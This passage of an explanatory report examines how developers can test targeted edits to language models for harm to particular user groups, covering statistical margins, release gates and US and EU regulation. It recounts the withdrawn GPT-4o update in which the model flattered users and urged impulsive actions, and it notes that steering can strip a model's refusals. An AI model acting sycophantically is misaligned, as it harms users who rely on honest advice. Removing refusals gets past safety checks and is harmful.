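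The margin needs a justification. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) used 3 points, or about 16 of its 542 coding tasks, and noted that this was less than the smallest gain from moving to a larger model (5.2 points). *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to models' activations, added a 7-point margin after its main results were known and rightly calls that analysis exploratory. A 3-point margin may be too generous for groups where errors are rare, since it would allow an error rate to double from 3% to 6%.

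Even a convincing pass applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its score on self-interest fell by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from a 3.2-point fall to a 1.4-point rise. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower than one trained only on good advice. Developers whose users can switch reasoning off should test both settings, although Kaplan's fine-tuning wasn't a targeted edit.

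### What to do about small groups

Intersections run out of cases quickly. Herlihy and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 hospital patients, of whom 620 were women over 80 and only 6 were Hispanic women over 80. One remedy is to borrow information from related groups. Their method, structured regression, predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, and lets the group differ from that prediction if the data support it. A simpler method that did about as well pulls each group's result towards the average:

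$$\hat L_g = \bar L + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}\,(L_g - \bar L)$$

For an edit, $L_g$ would be the group's observed loss, $\bar L$ the average loss across groups, $\tau^2$ the real variation between groups and $s_g^2$ the sampling variance. Suppose groups lose 1 point on average, their true losses typically differ from that average by 2 points, and one group with 25 cases appears to lose 20 points. With a 9% flip rate, the formula reduces that group's estimated loss to about 3 points. With 780 cases, the estimate would be about 16 points.

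Pooling made the estimates for small groups much more accurate on average, but it can hide the harm a developer is looking for. If an edit really broke a fifth of the answers for that small group alone, the pooled estimate would be badly wrong. The gain in certainty is also modest, since structured regression narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 20%. A developer should publish the raw result next to the pooled one and treat a large raw loss as a reason to collect more cases.

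Collecting more cases is the best remedy, but volunteers may differ from other members of their group, and asking the same few people repeatedly adds fewer independent cases than it seems to. Developers should also fix the number of cases in advance, because a developer who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will eventually get a good result by luck.

Synthetic and translated prompts are cheaper, but they may lack the features that cause the harm. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research showing that artificially generated AAE understates the effects of the real dialect. Its researchers translated real AAE tweets into standard English, then back into AAE to check the translations. If the original and the back-translation get different results, the translation may be at fault. Three native speakers also checked 2,000 examples. All three agreed on meaning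 91% of the time and on whether the back-translation sounded natural 80% of the time.

Running the same prompts before and after an edit cancels some translation errors, but it can't restore slang or grammar that the translation removed. It makes sense to use artificial prompts to look for problems and prompts from real speakers to support a claim of safety.

### When a difference is real but misleading

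With enough cases, a developer can be confident that one group lost more than another and still misunderstand why. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible prediction model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ. They suggest comparing each group with the whole population, reweighted to match the group on some other property $v$. For an edit, the comparison would be

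$$T_g = \text{loss}_g - \sum_v P(v \mid g)\,\text{loss}_v$$

Suppose an edit breaks 10% of answers to legal questions and nothing else. Legal questions make up 40% of what tenants ask and 10% of what students ask, so tenants lose 4 percentage points and students lose 1. After reweighting by topic, $T_g$ is zero for both groups. Tenants are still worse off, but the developer now knows to repair the legal answers instead of looking for a cause in how tenants write.

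Reweighting can't correct for people who are missing from the data for reasons connected with the result. If users leave after bad answers, the people an edit harms most will supply a shrinking share of the prompts in the developer's logs, and later tests will understate the harm to them. Pfohl and colleagues warn that in such cases comparisons by group, reweighted or not, are unreliable without explicit assumptions about who is missing and why. Adding more cases from the same logs would reduce the random error but not this bias.

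## How would a regression test for each group work?

To test each group for regressions, a developer would run the same cases through the original and the edited model, then block or limit the release if results for any group worsened by more than a set amount. Software developers have long used regression tests, and several recent tools adapt them to language models. None of these tools compares groups of people, so the developer would have to combine parts of them.

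### Why one failed case isn't enough

In ordinary software, the same input should always give the same output, so if a test passed yesterday and fails today, the latest change probably broke something, and the developer fixes it before release. This rule doesn't work for language models because some answers change by chance. Suppose each of 780 test cases has a 1% chance of going from right to wrong even if nobody changes the model. All 780 will pass only about once in 2,500 runs.

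Real updates change many more answers. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, tested how well five versions of GPT-3.5 recognised toxic comments, and treated each of the ten pairs of versions as an update. On average, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. When an update raised overall accuracy, it still broke at least one correct prediction 88% of the time. A developer who required every test case to pass could therefore rarely update the model.

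Overall accuracy doesn't show where the new errors are. In a set of 174 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 42.5% of the discussions were toxic, but they accounted for 90% of the new errors. Ma and colleagues therefore argue for testing slices, which are subsets of the test cases. The cases from one user group can serve as a slice. A slice fails only if its accuracy falls by more than a set threshold, so one chance error doesn't make it fail.

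The study also suggests that a developer who tests only borderline cases to save money would miss many of the new errors. The models were less certain on average about the predictions that changed, but about 64% of the new errors occurred in cases where the model had given the same answer 20 times in a row. More than half of the updates improved results with some prompt wordings and worsened them with others, so a developer should test an edit with the system prompt that the product uses.

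### How CASPER finds damaged slices

Ma and colleagues could split the GitHub discussions because earlier researchers had labelled them. When there are no labels, a developer has to find the slices first. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, automated this for an AI agent that repairs software. The agent reads a bug report, explores the code and writes a fix, which counts as a success if it passes the tests for that bug. They used 500 bugs from 12 Python projects. The method has five steps:

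1. Run the original system on all 500 bugs and record which fixes worked. Calculate ten measures of how the agent behaved on each bug, such as the share of its steps that it spent on testing.
2. Divide the bugs into slices of 5–19. An evolutionary search starts with random divisions, then repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It favours slices in which the agent nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, and in which its behaviour was similar from bug to bug.
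3. Run the changed system on one to four bugs from each slice.
4. Use a classifier, trained on other changes, to predict from these samples whether each slice got worse, got better or stayed the same.
5. Rank the slices, starting with those that the classifier predicts got worse. Within each category, put the slices where the agent's behaviour changed most in ways linked to success or failure at the top.

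Muse and colleagues tried this on four changes.

| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Model, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Prompt, with new instructions for submitting a fix | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt, with a new format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

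Three of the changes raised the overall success rate, but every change left some slices worse off. CASPER tended to rank those slices nearer the top than a random ranking did, and its ranking score was 7.7–49.5% higher, depending on the change and on how many bugs it sampled. These gains are probably optimistic, because Muse and colleagues reported the best of 12 variants of the method for each change. Sampling four bugs from each of 52 slices takes 208 runs, or about 42% of the full test.

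Some slices may have got worse only by chance, since one extra failure was enough to count. The search makes this more likely because it deliberately creates slices in which the agent nearly always succeeded. Such slices have little room to improve, so any random change will probably make them look worse. Running the unchanged system again would show how many slices appear to get worse by chance alone.

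CASPER's slices are kinds of task, not populations. Each slice contains bugs that the agent handled in similar ways, and someone would still have to work out what those bugs are about and whose requests resemble them. Using CASPER on a chatbot would also require different behavioural measures. The method is therefore better suited to searching for unexpected damage than to testing groups a developer has already chosen.

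### Can training protect every group?

A developer can also try to prevent new errors while training the update. The usual method, compatibility training, adds a penalty for errors on cases that the old model got right. Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, tried this on an image classifier after swapping some of the "car" and "truck" labels in its new training data. The penalty raised overall accuracy and reduced new errors, but accuracy on cars and trucks often stayed below the overall figure. The penalty does not depend on which group a case belongs to, so it gives no extra protection to the group that is losing most.

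Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility*, instead direct the training at whichever group compares worst with the old model. In simplified form, they look for the new model $h$ that solves

$$\min_h \max_g \big(L_g(h) - L_g(h_{\text{old}})\big)$$

where $L_g$ is group $g$'s average loss. During training, the groups that compare worst gain weight, while the others keep at least a minimum weight.

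They tested this on celebrity photographs divided into four groups by gender and hair colour. Each update added photographs of only one group. When the original model had been trained to protect its weakest group, ordinary retraining lowered accuracy for the worst-affected group by 48.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for their method. On two other sets of images, their method reduced that loss from 15.1 to 3.8 points and from 11.1 to 5.8.

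The 48-point loss is an unusually favourable comparison for the new method. The protected model was at least 90% accurate for every group, while an ordinarily trained one was 37% accurate for its weakest, so ordinary retraining had mostly undone the earlier protection. When the original model had no protection, the new method reduced the worst loss only from 4.7 to 1.5 points. Training for the weakest group again, without reference to the old model, did nearly as well as the new method, with a loss of 3.4 points instead of 1.7.

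Bertran and colleagues also tried training the new model to match the old one case by case. With the protected original, the worst-affected group still lost 41.1 points, so case-by-case matching worked badly in training too. These results all come from image classifiers. A developer who uses such methods would still need to test every group on new data, as with Hashemizadeh and colleagues' limits for pruned models.

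### Automatic release gates

A release gate is an automatic check that blocks a new version unless its results meet stated limits. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes one built for small text classifiers. The gate stores a fixed set of test texts and the last accepted version's answers, then runs each new version on the same texts. Many of the tests make a small change, such as a typo or extra spaces, that shouldn't affect the answer.

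In a pilot with three kinds of update, Hossain and colleagues made 81 comparisons. The tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy on the original texts from 46% to 73%, so a release check based only on accuracy would have approved the update. But among texts that both versions classified correctly, the share that stayed correct when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

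The stored texts and answers would work equally well for groups of users, but the test would have to drop the restriction to texts that both versions classify correctly, because that restriction would exclude every answer the edit broke.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing chatbot that had not yet launched. The gate sets limits on five measures, including task success (at least 80%), safety (at least 95%) and citing sources when an answer needs them (at least 80%). It approves a version that meets every limit, rejects one if any measure falls below 70% of its limit, and sends the rest to a person for review. Over 38 runs, it approved 36 versions and rejected two, both because they cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them.

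There is little independent evidence that these decisions were right. When two people judged 60 of the chatbot's answers, one agreed with the automated verdicts only slightly more often than chance, and the other no more often than chance. This is partly because 16 of the 20 answers that had failed the automated check were too slow, which the raters couldn't see. The gate also has no separate limits for individual groups. If a group that supplied 10% of the tests fell from 95% success to zero while everyone else stayed at 95%, overall success would be 85.5%, and the version would pass.

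Separate limits can catch problems that an average hides. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), Maiorano tested a gate for a system that sorts customer support tickets. The gate rejected all four deliberately flawed prompts. One of them sent 7 percentage points more tickets to the right department but followed company policy 8 points less often, so an average of the two measures would barely have changed. The same reasoning supports a separate limit for each group. This gate had no separate limits by language, even though one of its datasets contained both English and German tickets.

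The test included no harmless changes, so it can't show how often the gate would reject one. For one of the four prompts, the measures fell by only 1–3 points, which is one or two tickets out of 60. A gate sensitive enough to catch such small drops would probably produce many false alarms.

### A protocol for one steering change

Suppose a developer wants to add a steering vector so that a chatbot refuses fewer harmless requests. Before testing, they write down the groups and the margins. The groups are people who write in standard English, people who write in African American English, English learners, and speakers of Spanish, Hindi and Swahili. No group may lose more than 3 percentage points of correct and useful answers, and needless refusals must fall by at least half. The developer will also report harmful answers and replies in the wrong language for each group.

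Next, the developer freezes the test cases. With about 1,200 prompts per group and a 9% flip rate, a harmless vector has roughly an 80% chance of passing in all six groups. Some prompts should be close to the border between harmless and harmful, because that is where this vector should have the most effect. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) shows how much the choice of test cases can matter. A gate for AI-written code repairs released 41% of the wrong repairs when it used typical inputs, but only 6.5% once one input exercised the change the repair was supposed to handle. The developer also sets aside separate prompts for tuning the vector and searching for problems.

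They then run both versions with the same system prompt and settings, and store all the answers. Running the original version twice shows how many answers change by chance. The table gives invented results for each group. The fourth column is the upper limit from the non-inferiority test described earlier, and a group passes if this limit is below 3 points.

| Group | Answers that flipped | Observed loss (points) | Loss could plausibly be as high as | Result |
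|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 6% | −0.5 | 0.7 | Pass |
| African American English | 7% | 0.3 | 1.6 | Pass |
| English learners | 8% | 0.8 | 2.1 | Pass |
| Spanish | 7% | 0.4 | 1.7 | Pass |
| Hindi | 10% | 1.8 | 3.3 | Inconclusive |
| Swahili | 14% | 6.0 | 7.8 | Fail |

If standard English made up 90% of the chatbot's traffic and each of the other groups 2%, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.3 points, so a gate that used only the average would release the vector to everyone.

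The developer also searches for slices that nobody listed, by looking for properties that the newly wrong answers share and checking any pattern on prompts not used in the search. Srivastava and colleagues reversed many of the labels on comedy reviews in new training data, then used the data to update a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. At some levels of mislabelling, accuracy rose for both positive and negative reviews but fell for comedies, so a test of only the positive and negative groups would have missed the damage. At one of those levels, comedies accounted for 59.5% of the new errors, compared with 20% when the labels were correct.

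With these results, the developer can release the vector for the four groups that passed and keep it off for Hindi and Swahili prompts. Hindi needs a second test with more prompts, because the true loss could be on either side of the margin. For Swahili, the developer can recalibrate the vector using the idea behind Bertran and colleagues' method. They try several strengths on the tuning prompts and choose the one with the smallest loss among those that still cut needless refusals by half. The new setting then has to pass on fresh prompts. If no setting passes, they withdraw the vector for Swahili. If most groups had failed, they would withdraw it altogether.

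This kind of restriction suits steering because a developer can switch a vector on or off for each request, and the language of a prompt is easy to detect. It would be harder with a knowledge edit that changes the weights, since the developer would have to run two copies of the model. Restricting an edit by race would mean guessing each user's race, so it would be better to change or withdraw the edit. Restriction would also leave Swahili speakers with the needless refusals that the vector was meant to reduce.

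After release, the developer keeps a small random share of each group's chats on the original model for a few weeks and compares refusals, repeated requests and abandoned chats between the two versions. Because chats are assigned at random, the comparison can also show whether the edit is causing people to leave. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a similar routine for fields such as healthcare. After any change to the model, the prompts or the reference documents, the developer would rerun a fixed set of tests, compare measures of bias with the old results, and accept or reverse the change.

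Some parts of this protocol have more evidence behind them than others.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fix groups and margins in advance | Proposal. Maiorano's gates had preset limits but none for groups |
| Freeze cases and compare versions | Hossain and colleagues tested this on small classifiers, and Maiorano on prompts for sorting tickets |
| Test each group against a margin | Researchers have used the statistics to compare models, but not to decide whether to release an edit |
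| Search for unexpected slices | Muse and colleagues tested this on software repair |
| Release or reject | Maiorano tested this on two systems, without groups |
| Restrict or recalibrate for one group | Proposal |
| Monitor each group after release | Proposal |

None of these studies applied the whole sequence to a targeted edit.

### Who should set the margins?

Developers usually set the limits themselves. For the marketing chatbot, Maiorano based them on pilot runs, in which task success was about 92–95%. The limit of 80% left room for new features and harder tests, but the chatbot could lose 12 points and still pass. A limit chosen this way reflects what the system normally achieves, not how much harm its users would accept. If a developer set a separate limit for each group this way, groups that already got worse answers would get lower limits, which would preserve the existing inequalities.

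It makes more sense to base each margin on how much an error harms the person who receives it. A loss of 3 points may be tolerable for film trivia but far too large for drug doses. The developer knows which margins are technically feasible, but members of the affected groups are likely to know more about the consequences of a bad answer. It is therefore reasonable for the developer to propose margins, for people from those groups to comment, and for someone outside the team that made the edit to approve them before any results arrive. Where the law sets a stricter limit, that limit applies.

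A 3-point margin requires roughly the same number of cases whether a group has ten thousand members or ten million, but those cases are much harder to find for the smaller group. A developer might be tempted to loosen the margin for small groups so that fewer cases are needed, but this would give the people with the least data the weakest protection. Keeping the margin and reporting the result as inconclusive when there are too few cases is more honest, and it also gives the developer a reason to collect more data.

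### Vetoes, stale tests and costs

The most serious objection is that a loss for any one group could block a useful edit. If an edit stops a model from giving dangerous medical advice, blocking it because one group lost 4 points on general knowledge would leave everyone at risk, including that group. Srivastava and colleagues accept that new errors can be worth tolerating when the affected cases are rare and the stakes are low. In this example the stakes are high, but they are a reason to release the edit.

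If an edit fails the test for a group, the developer should have to either restrict the edit or override the result and publish the reason. Overrides are easy to justify for urgent safety fixes but much harder for optional changes, such as a friendlier tone. Developers might override the result whenever the group is small, and the test would then fail to protect small groups. Publishing every override would at least make that pattern visible.

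Another objection is that fixed tests go out of date. In four weeks, the marketing chatbot's main test set grew from 59 questions to 133 as its developer found new problems. Task success tended to fall over the same period, probably because the questions got harder, so early and late scores aren't directly comparable. Running the original model on the new questions too solves this. A test also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting an edit until it passes. Keeping some cases the same and replacing others at each release would reduce both problems.

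The computation needed also rises with the number of groups. Each additional test added about 6 seconds to Maiorano's runs. At that speed, running 1,200 prompts for each of six groups, twice on the original model and once on the edited model, would take 36 hours if the prompts ran one at a time. Twenty groups with 1,550 prompts each would take 155 hours. Running prompts in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the computation.

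Hossain and colleagues' tool offers a quick check on a small sample for routine changes and a full test before release. CASPER's sampling could also help a developer decide where to look first. Small samples can give early warning of a large loss, but they can't show that no group lost more than 3 points.

Collecting 1,200 realistic prompts from each group and finding speakers to check the marking may cost more than the computing time. A developer can spread that cost over many edits, but only if they keep replacing prompts that are outdated or that the team has used for tuning.

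## What testing by group do developers and regulators require now?

No US or EU rule appears to require a developer to compare each group's results before and after a targeted edit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest with its nonbinding recommendations for changes to AI medical devices. The leading AI companies publish comparisons of new models with old ones, sometimes broken down by language, but they disclose very little about whether they use targeted edits in their products.

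### Do companies use targeted edits in products?

The clearest public case is a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The safeguard made the model less useful for some kinds of AI development. In the original system card (a developer's account of a model's tests and safeguards), quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would use methods such as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", and that users wouldn't see it. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

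The safeguard would have affected about 30% or more of those organisations' requests if each sent an average amount of traffic, and at least 3% if each sent ten times the average. Anthropic intended the users it was targeting to get worse answers, but anyone the safeguard caught by mistake would have got them too, with no way of knowing. Anthropic's estimate doesn't separate the two groups.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and many researchers were angry too. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. It isn't clear how much the original safeguard relied on steering and how much on the other methods.

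Most other public uses of steering are demonstrations. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) describes a website where the company Ramp lets people steer an open model, Gemma 3 27B. Ramp tested 1,280 configurations to choose the layers and strengths. Goedecke's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again* suggests that big AI companies don't offer steering to customers because the companies can train the behaviour they want, their customers can't reach the activations, and a prompt is usually enough. People who modify open models have more use for steering because it and similar methods can remove a model's refusals, as readers of Goedecke's post pointed out. People who make such changes often work alone, and probably few of them test the result by group.

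No leading laboratory seems to have disclosed using knowledge edits to correct facts in a product. That may be because few do, since a product can look facts up instead, which Ren and colleagues found worked better. But a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, so the lack of disclosure is weak evidence that such edits are rare.

### What do companies report when they change a model?

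Companies routinely compare a new model with the one it replaces. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 presents the model as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6 and rates its alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

Some reports also give results by language. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, listed scores on a translated exam in more than a dozen languages next to those of an older model, o3. A reader could calculate an accuracy gap for each language from such a table, but could learn little from it about dialects, less fluent writers or open-ended answers.

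The bigger problem is that system cards usually accompany major releases, but a developer could add a steering vector between them, when the public typically gets only short release notes. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its notes on an update between major releases hadn't contained enough information about the changes.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

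That update, released in April 2025, is a well-documented case of a change that got through release tests. OpenAI had put GPT-4o through new post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves, and had combined several changes, so the update wasn't a targeted edit. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

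OpenAI had run several kinds of check before the full release.

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on malicious users, with some on topics such as suicide and health |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

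None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data than to its testers' doubts, and finished the rollout on April 25. Late on April 27 it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began fully restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Splitting these results by group probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because they included no sycophancy score. Splitting the user ratings might even have been misleading. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so people harmed by the flattery may have rated it highly. A developer needs a measure of harm that doesn't depend on users' approval.

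Grouping users by task might have helped OpenAI choose that measure. The company acknowledged that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this hadn't been a primary focus. A test set built from such conversations would have been more likely to reveal sycophancy.

Each change had also looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early view was that the combination caused the problem. A developer who makes several targeted edits should therefore test the final model as well as each edit.

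OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a release, and to explain small updates better. It didn't promise to break results down by user group, although it had accepted in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

### The FDA's plan for planned changes

The maker of a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission again before it makes a significant change. Under a law from December 2022, the maker can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the listed changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in final form that August, covers AI devices. A plan has three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk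 (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. One could be better performance for a defined subpopulation.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes pass marks, and checks that performance outside the target doesn't get worse, which is much the same idea as specificity.
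3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, both separately and in combination.

The maker should also watch for changes in performance for subpopulations after release, and decide in advance when it would reverse an update.

An earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), is more detailed. The FDA recommended test data that represent the patients who will use the device, including people who belong to more than one group. Makers were to consider which high-risk subgroups needed testing. They wouldn't release a change that failed its preset criteria unless they could resolve the failure.

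The FDA also recommended comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This guards against gradual decline. Suppose a maker allows each update to lower a group's accuracy by up to 3 points, and five updates in a row each lower it by 2. Every update would pass when compared with the previous version, but the group's accuracy would be 10 points lower than with the original device.

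The FDA wrote mainly about retraining, but some of its questions would also apply to a targeted edit. For example, it asked makers who change only part of a model how they would ensure that other functions stayed the same.

These are recommendations, and a maker can take another approach that satisfies the law. But a maker who departs from its authorised plan may be selling an adulterated or misbranded device, according to Brown and Szewczyk. A limit on each group's loss would therefore have legal force if the maker wrote one into the plan. However, the maker proposes the measures, sample sizes and pass marks, and the 2024 text set no maximum loss for any group.

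### Medical devices built on someone else's model

Many newer devices rely on a general-purpose model from another company, which could edit the model without the device maker's knowledge. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, and the FDA asked how makers could detect changes to the underlying model. Makers might use contracts or technical controls to do this.

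Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten things that the FDA suggests testing, including performance across subgroups such as people with different dialects, accents and levels of literacy. After a change, the maker could retest the device on the same abilities. Together, the two would come very close to a before-and-after test for each group. But the FDA's discussion paper isn't even draft guidance, and the agency was only collecting comments on it, with a deadline of October 19, 2026.

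The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this. But monitoring could take too long to detect harm to small groups. If a group supplies 10 of a device's 1,000 weekly cases, it would take about a year and a half to collect 780 cases from that group, the number needed to detect a 3-point loss in the earlier worked example. Patients in the group could receive worse results during that time.

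### EU and US law

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for performance by group, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and some medical devices. The provider's technical documentation must include the system's accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. These figures don't show how much an edit changed the system's accuracy for each group.

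The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A targeted edit that badly harmed one group might qualify, but a provider that doesn't test by group may not find out that the edit affected compliance.

The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

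General-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which don't include reporting accuracy by user group. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on these models, a company that modifies another company's model generally counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A targeted edit that takes seconds would never reach that threshold, however much harm it did.

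US state laws on frontier models (the most capable ones) focus on catastrophes. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. They must list the languages the model supports, but they don't have to report how well it works in each. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harm and doesn't require results by group.

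New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The deadline for the next audit depends on the date of the last one, even if the developer has changed the tool since.

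| Rule or proposal | Results by group | Comparison with the earlier version | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Recommended | Recommended | No, but an authorised plan is |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Under discussion | Under discussion | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | New assessment after a substantial modification | Yes, from the dates that apply |
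| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Required for sex and race or ethnicity | Not required | Yes |

Testing requirements therefore depend more on the product than on the edit. Suppose an edit makes a model worse at calculating drug doses for people who write in Spanish. If the model is part of a medical device with an authorised plan, the maker may have to test for this before releasing the change. If the same model is a general chatbot, none of these rules clearly requires anyone to test for it, even though the user could get the same wrong dose.
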